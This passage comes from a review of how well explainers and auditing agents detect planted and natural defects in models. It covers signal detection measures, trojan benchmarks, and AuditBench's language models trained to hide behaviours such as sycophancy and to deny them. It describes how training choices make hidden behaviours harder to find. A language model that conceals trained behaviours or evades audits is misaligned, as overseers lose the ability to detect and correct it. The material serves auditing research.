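| 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

If the prompt that asks about defects moves an explainer's results from the first row to the second, the explainer catches more defects only because the prompt has lowered its threshold for flagging a feature. Its ability to distinguish defects from sound features has hardly changed. An explainer with the results in the third row catches as many defects as one with the results in the first, but it is much worse at distinguishing them from sound features.

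The same analysis can show why the explainer flagged so few sensible-sounding defects. For that, half of the sound models should rely on evidence that sounds odd but is legitimate, such as the lack of family support that raised a student's predicted chance of passing. The other half should rely on evidence that sounds ordinary. The ten false alarms could then divide in different ways:

| False alarms | d′, absurd or odd | d′, sensible or ordinary | c, absurd or odd | c, sensible or ordinary |
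|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 odd, 1 ordinary | 1.76 | 1.80 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| 5 odd, 5 ordinary | 2.12 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

In the first case, the explainer distinguishes defects from legitimate evidence equally well in both groups, but it needs much stronger grounds to flag a feature that sounds sensible. Asking about defects could help by lowering that threshold. In the second case, the explainer is also much worse at telling sensible-sounding defects from legitimate evidence, so asking for more flags would mostly add false alarms.

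Fifty sound models per group are too few for a firm conclusion, because one more false alarm among the ordinary models in the first case would lower d′ from 1.80 to 1.50. The formulas assume that the explainer's suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for defective and sound models. Experimenters could check this by having the explainer rate its suspicion from 0 to 100 and calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at many thresholds.

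### How often searchers have found planted defects

Researchers have tested explanation methods on planted defects for years. *What Do You See?* (2020) evaluated seven methods on 36 image classifiers with trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and called for more benchmarks and debugging tests.

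In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Four were triggered by a small image pasted into the picture, four by an artistic style applied to the whole picture, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork that made the classifier report a cicada. Nine methods generated or selected pictures meant to reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

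The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and no method worked in general for the style triggers. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed at random, then (49 − 12.5) ÷ (100 − 12.5), or about 42%, did recognise it. The share may be lower in an audit, where nobody supplies a list that contains the answer.

A follow-up contest provided no such list for its four secret triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries named all four triggers and that one of those two also beat the 49% record. Both entries used a comparison with a network without trojans, which an auditor often lacks.

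Several of these methods also favour absurd triggers by design. In the 2023 benchmark, the researchers chose the answer for each trigger at random, so a fork, for example, triggered the answer "cicada". Two of the contest entries then penalised candidate triggers that resembled the class they produced. This penalty helps to find triggers like the fork, but it could discard a sensible-sounding cue like the chest drain.

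*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

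An agent can succeed on this measure even if nine out of ten of its guesses are wrong. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark also lacks sound models on which to count false alarms. In some of its mistakes, the agent seemed to replace an odd flaw with a familiar one. One model grew drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent interpreted this as sycophancy, even though it had received summaries that described the behaviour directly. A bias towards familiar stories therefore does not always make a model look sound.

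Plumb and colleagues come closest to measuring both kinds of error. Their discovery rate is the share of true blindspots that a method finds, and their false discovery rate is the share of reported blindspots that are not real. The false discovery rate corresponds to the share of flags that were wrong in the 1,000-model audit (76%), not to the false-alarm rate.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, real photographs |
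|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Discovery rates were much lower for real photographs, even though the researchers relaxed the standard for a match. They could not calculate the false discovery rate for these photographs, because a reported blindspot that nobody had planted might still be real. The methods also return groups of images without descriptions, so their output cannot give a false reason for a defect or present the true reason as sensible.

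### Planted and natural defects

Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a similar problem in 33 language models trained to have a narrow trait. The training left such clear traces in the models' internal activity, even on unrelated text, that an AI agent could use them to identify the training's purpose. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible, provided the model still learns the trait.

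The way researchers plant a defect also affects how often others find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest. A flagging rate measured on one type of planted defect may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another. Similarly, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods for correcting shortcuts on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise choosing the benchmark most like the problem at hand.

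Natural defects avoid the artificiality of planted ones, but someone has to confirm that the model uses each suspected shortcut. That requires a controlled change to the input, such as removing the chest drain from an X-ray while leaving the lung unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their text edits can't hold every other property fixed, so the measured effect may include the effects of other changes.

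Published expert explanations cannot safely replace such tests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a component that researchers had labelled as attending to the previous token. On 150 new texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An automated explainer that gave a different description might have been right.

Nobody knows how many natural defects a model has, so an experimenter can calculate only the share of known defects that an explainer flags. A model may still have defects when a search finds none. In one set of answers rated by people, Ravuru and Srivastava found no significant shortcuts among 95 candidates, but they could not tell whether none existed or their short programs were unable to express them.

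Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of real defects. Suppose one search confirms 20 defects and another confirms 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first search found two thirds of the second's defects, so its 20 may be about two thirds of all defects, which would put the total at about 30. If both searches tend to miss sensible-sounding shortcuts, the estimate will be too low.

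### Searching without a prepared list

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, published a method in October 2026 that could supply candidates for such a search. It examines vision-language models that rank pictures by how well they match a phrase, and it does not need a list of suspected shortcuts. One model captions every picture in a collection, and another extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. The method then calculates how much more often each item appears among the top-ranked pictures than in the whole collection:

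Δ = share of top-ranked pictures with the item − share of all pictures with the item

For example, with the query "person", one ranking model favoured pictures whose captions mentioned smiling. The share of such pictures was 12.3 percentage points higher among the top-ranked pictures than in the whole collection.

The captioning model may be biased, but Parent and colleagues prove that this need not reverse the result. If the model's captions include an item for a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't, the expected measured difference is (α − β) times the true difference. Suppose 40% of all faces and 60% of the top-ranked faces are smiling, and the model labels 70% of smiling faces and 10% of other faces as smiling. The measured shares are then 34% and 46%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 12 but keeps its sign.

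The proof assumes that the captioning model makes errors at the same rates in the top-ranked pictures as in the whole collection. A bias towards coherent stories could break that assumption. Suppose 40% of the faces are smiling in both sets, but the captioning model invents smiles in 20% of the unsmiling faces among the top-ranked pictures because those faces look friendlier, and makes no other errors. The measured share would be 52% there and still 40% overall, a difference of 12 points where none exists. The researchers usually report differences above five points. An item the captioning model never mentions will not appear in the results.

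Parent and colleagues took 15 associations found in one collection of faces and checked them in another, where 14 kept their direction. They also used the items to predict which pictures would rank in the top 5%. With 16 items, the average accuracy score was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results suggest the method finds stable patterns in what a model ranks highly. They don't show that the model relies on each item, since smiling faces might also be better lit, or what share of all shortcuts the method finds. The researchers note that the method does not determine whether an association is harmful or relevant to the context. Someone would still have to confirm each candidate by intervention and decide whether it is a defect.

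### What an experimenter could reuse

Much of the material for the protocol already exists:

| Part of the protocol | Existing source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Models with planted shortcuts | SAIA's 130 image classifiers | Sound counterparts |
| Matched sound models | The paired audio classifiers | More than five pairs, and the same clips for both |
| Confirmation of reliance | Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score; edited texts in *UNMASK* | Edits that change only the shortcut |
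| Natural candidates | Salient ImageNet's core and spurious labels; *SPELUNKA* | Expert judgements for a stated use |
| False discoveries | Plumb and colleagues' synthetic images | A version for written explanations |
| Coding of approval | None of these benchmarks | Blind raters and agreed standards |

SAIA's classifiers would be the easiest to adapt. Setting a classifier's discount factor to zero would produce a counterpart without the defect that uses the same object detector. The 60 detectors with gender and age preferences already come in familiar and reversed versions, which would help vary how sensible a shortcut seems.

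Those 60 would not be enough on their own, because language models are trained on a lot of text about gender bias and may flag a preference for aprons on women because it is a familiar stereotype. The test would also need familiar pairings that are not social stereotypes, such as boats with water, in uses where experts agree that the water should not count.
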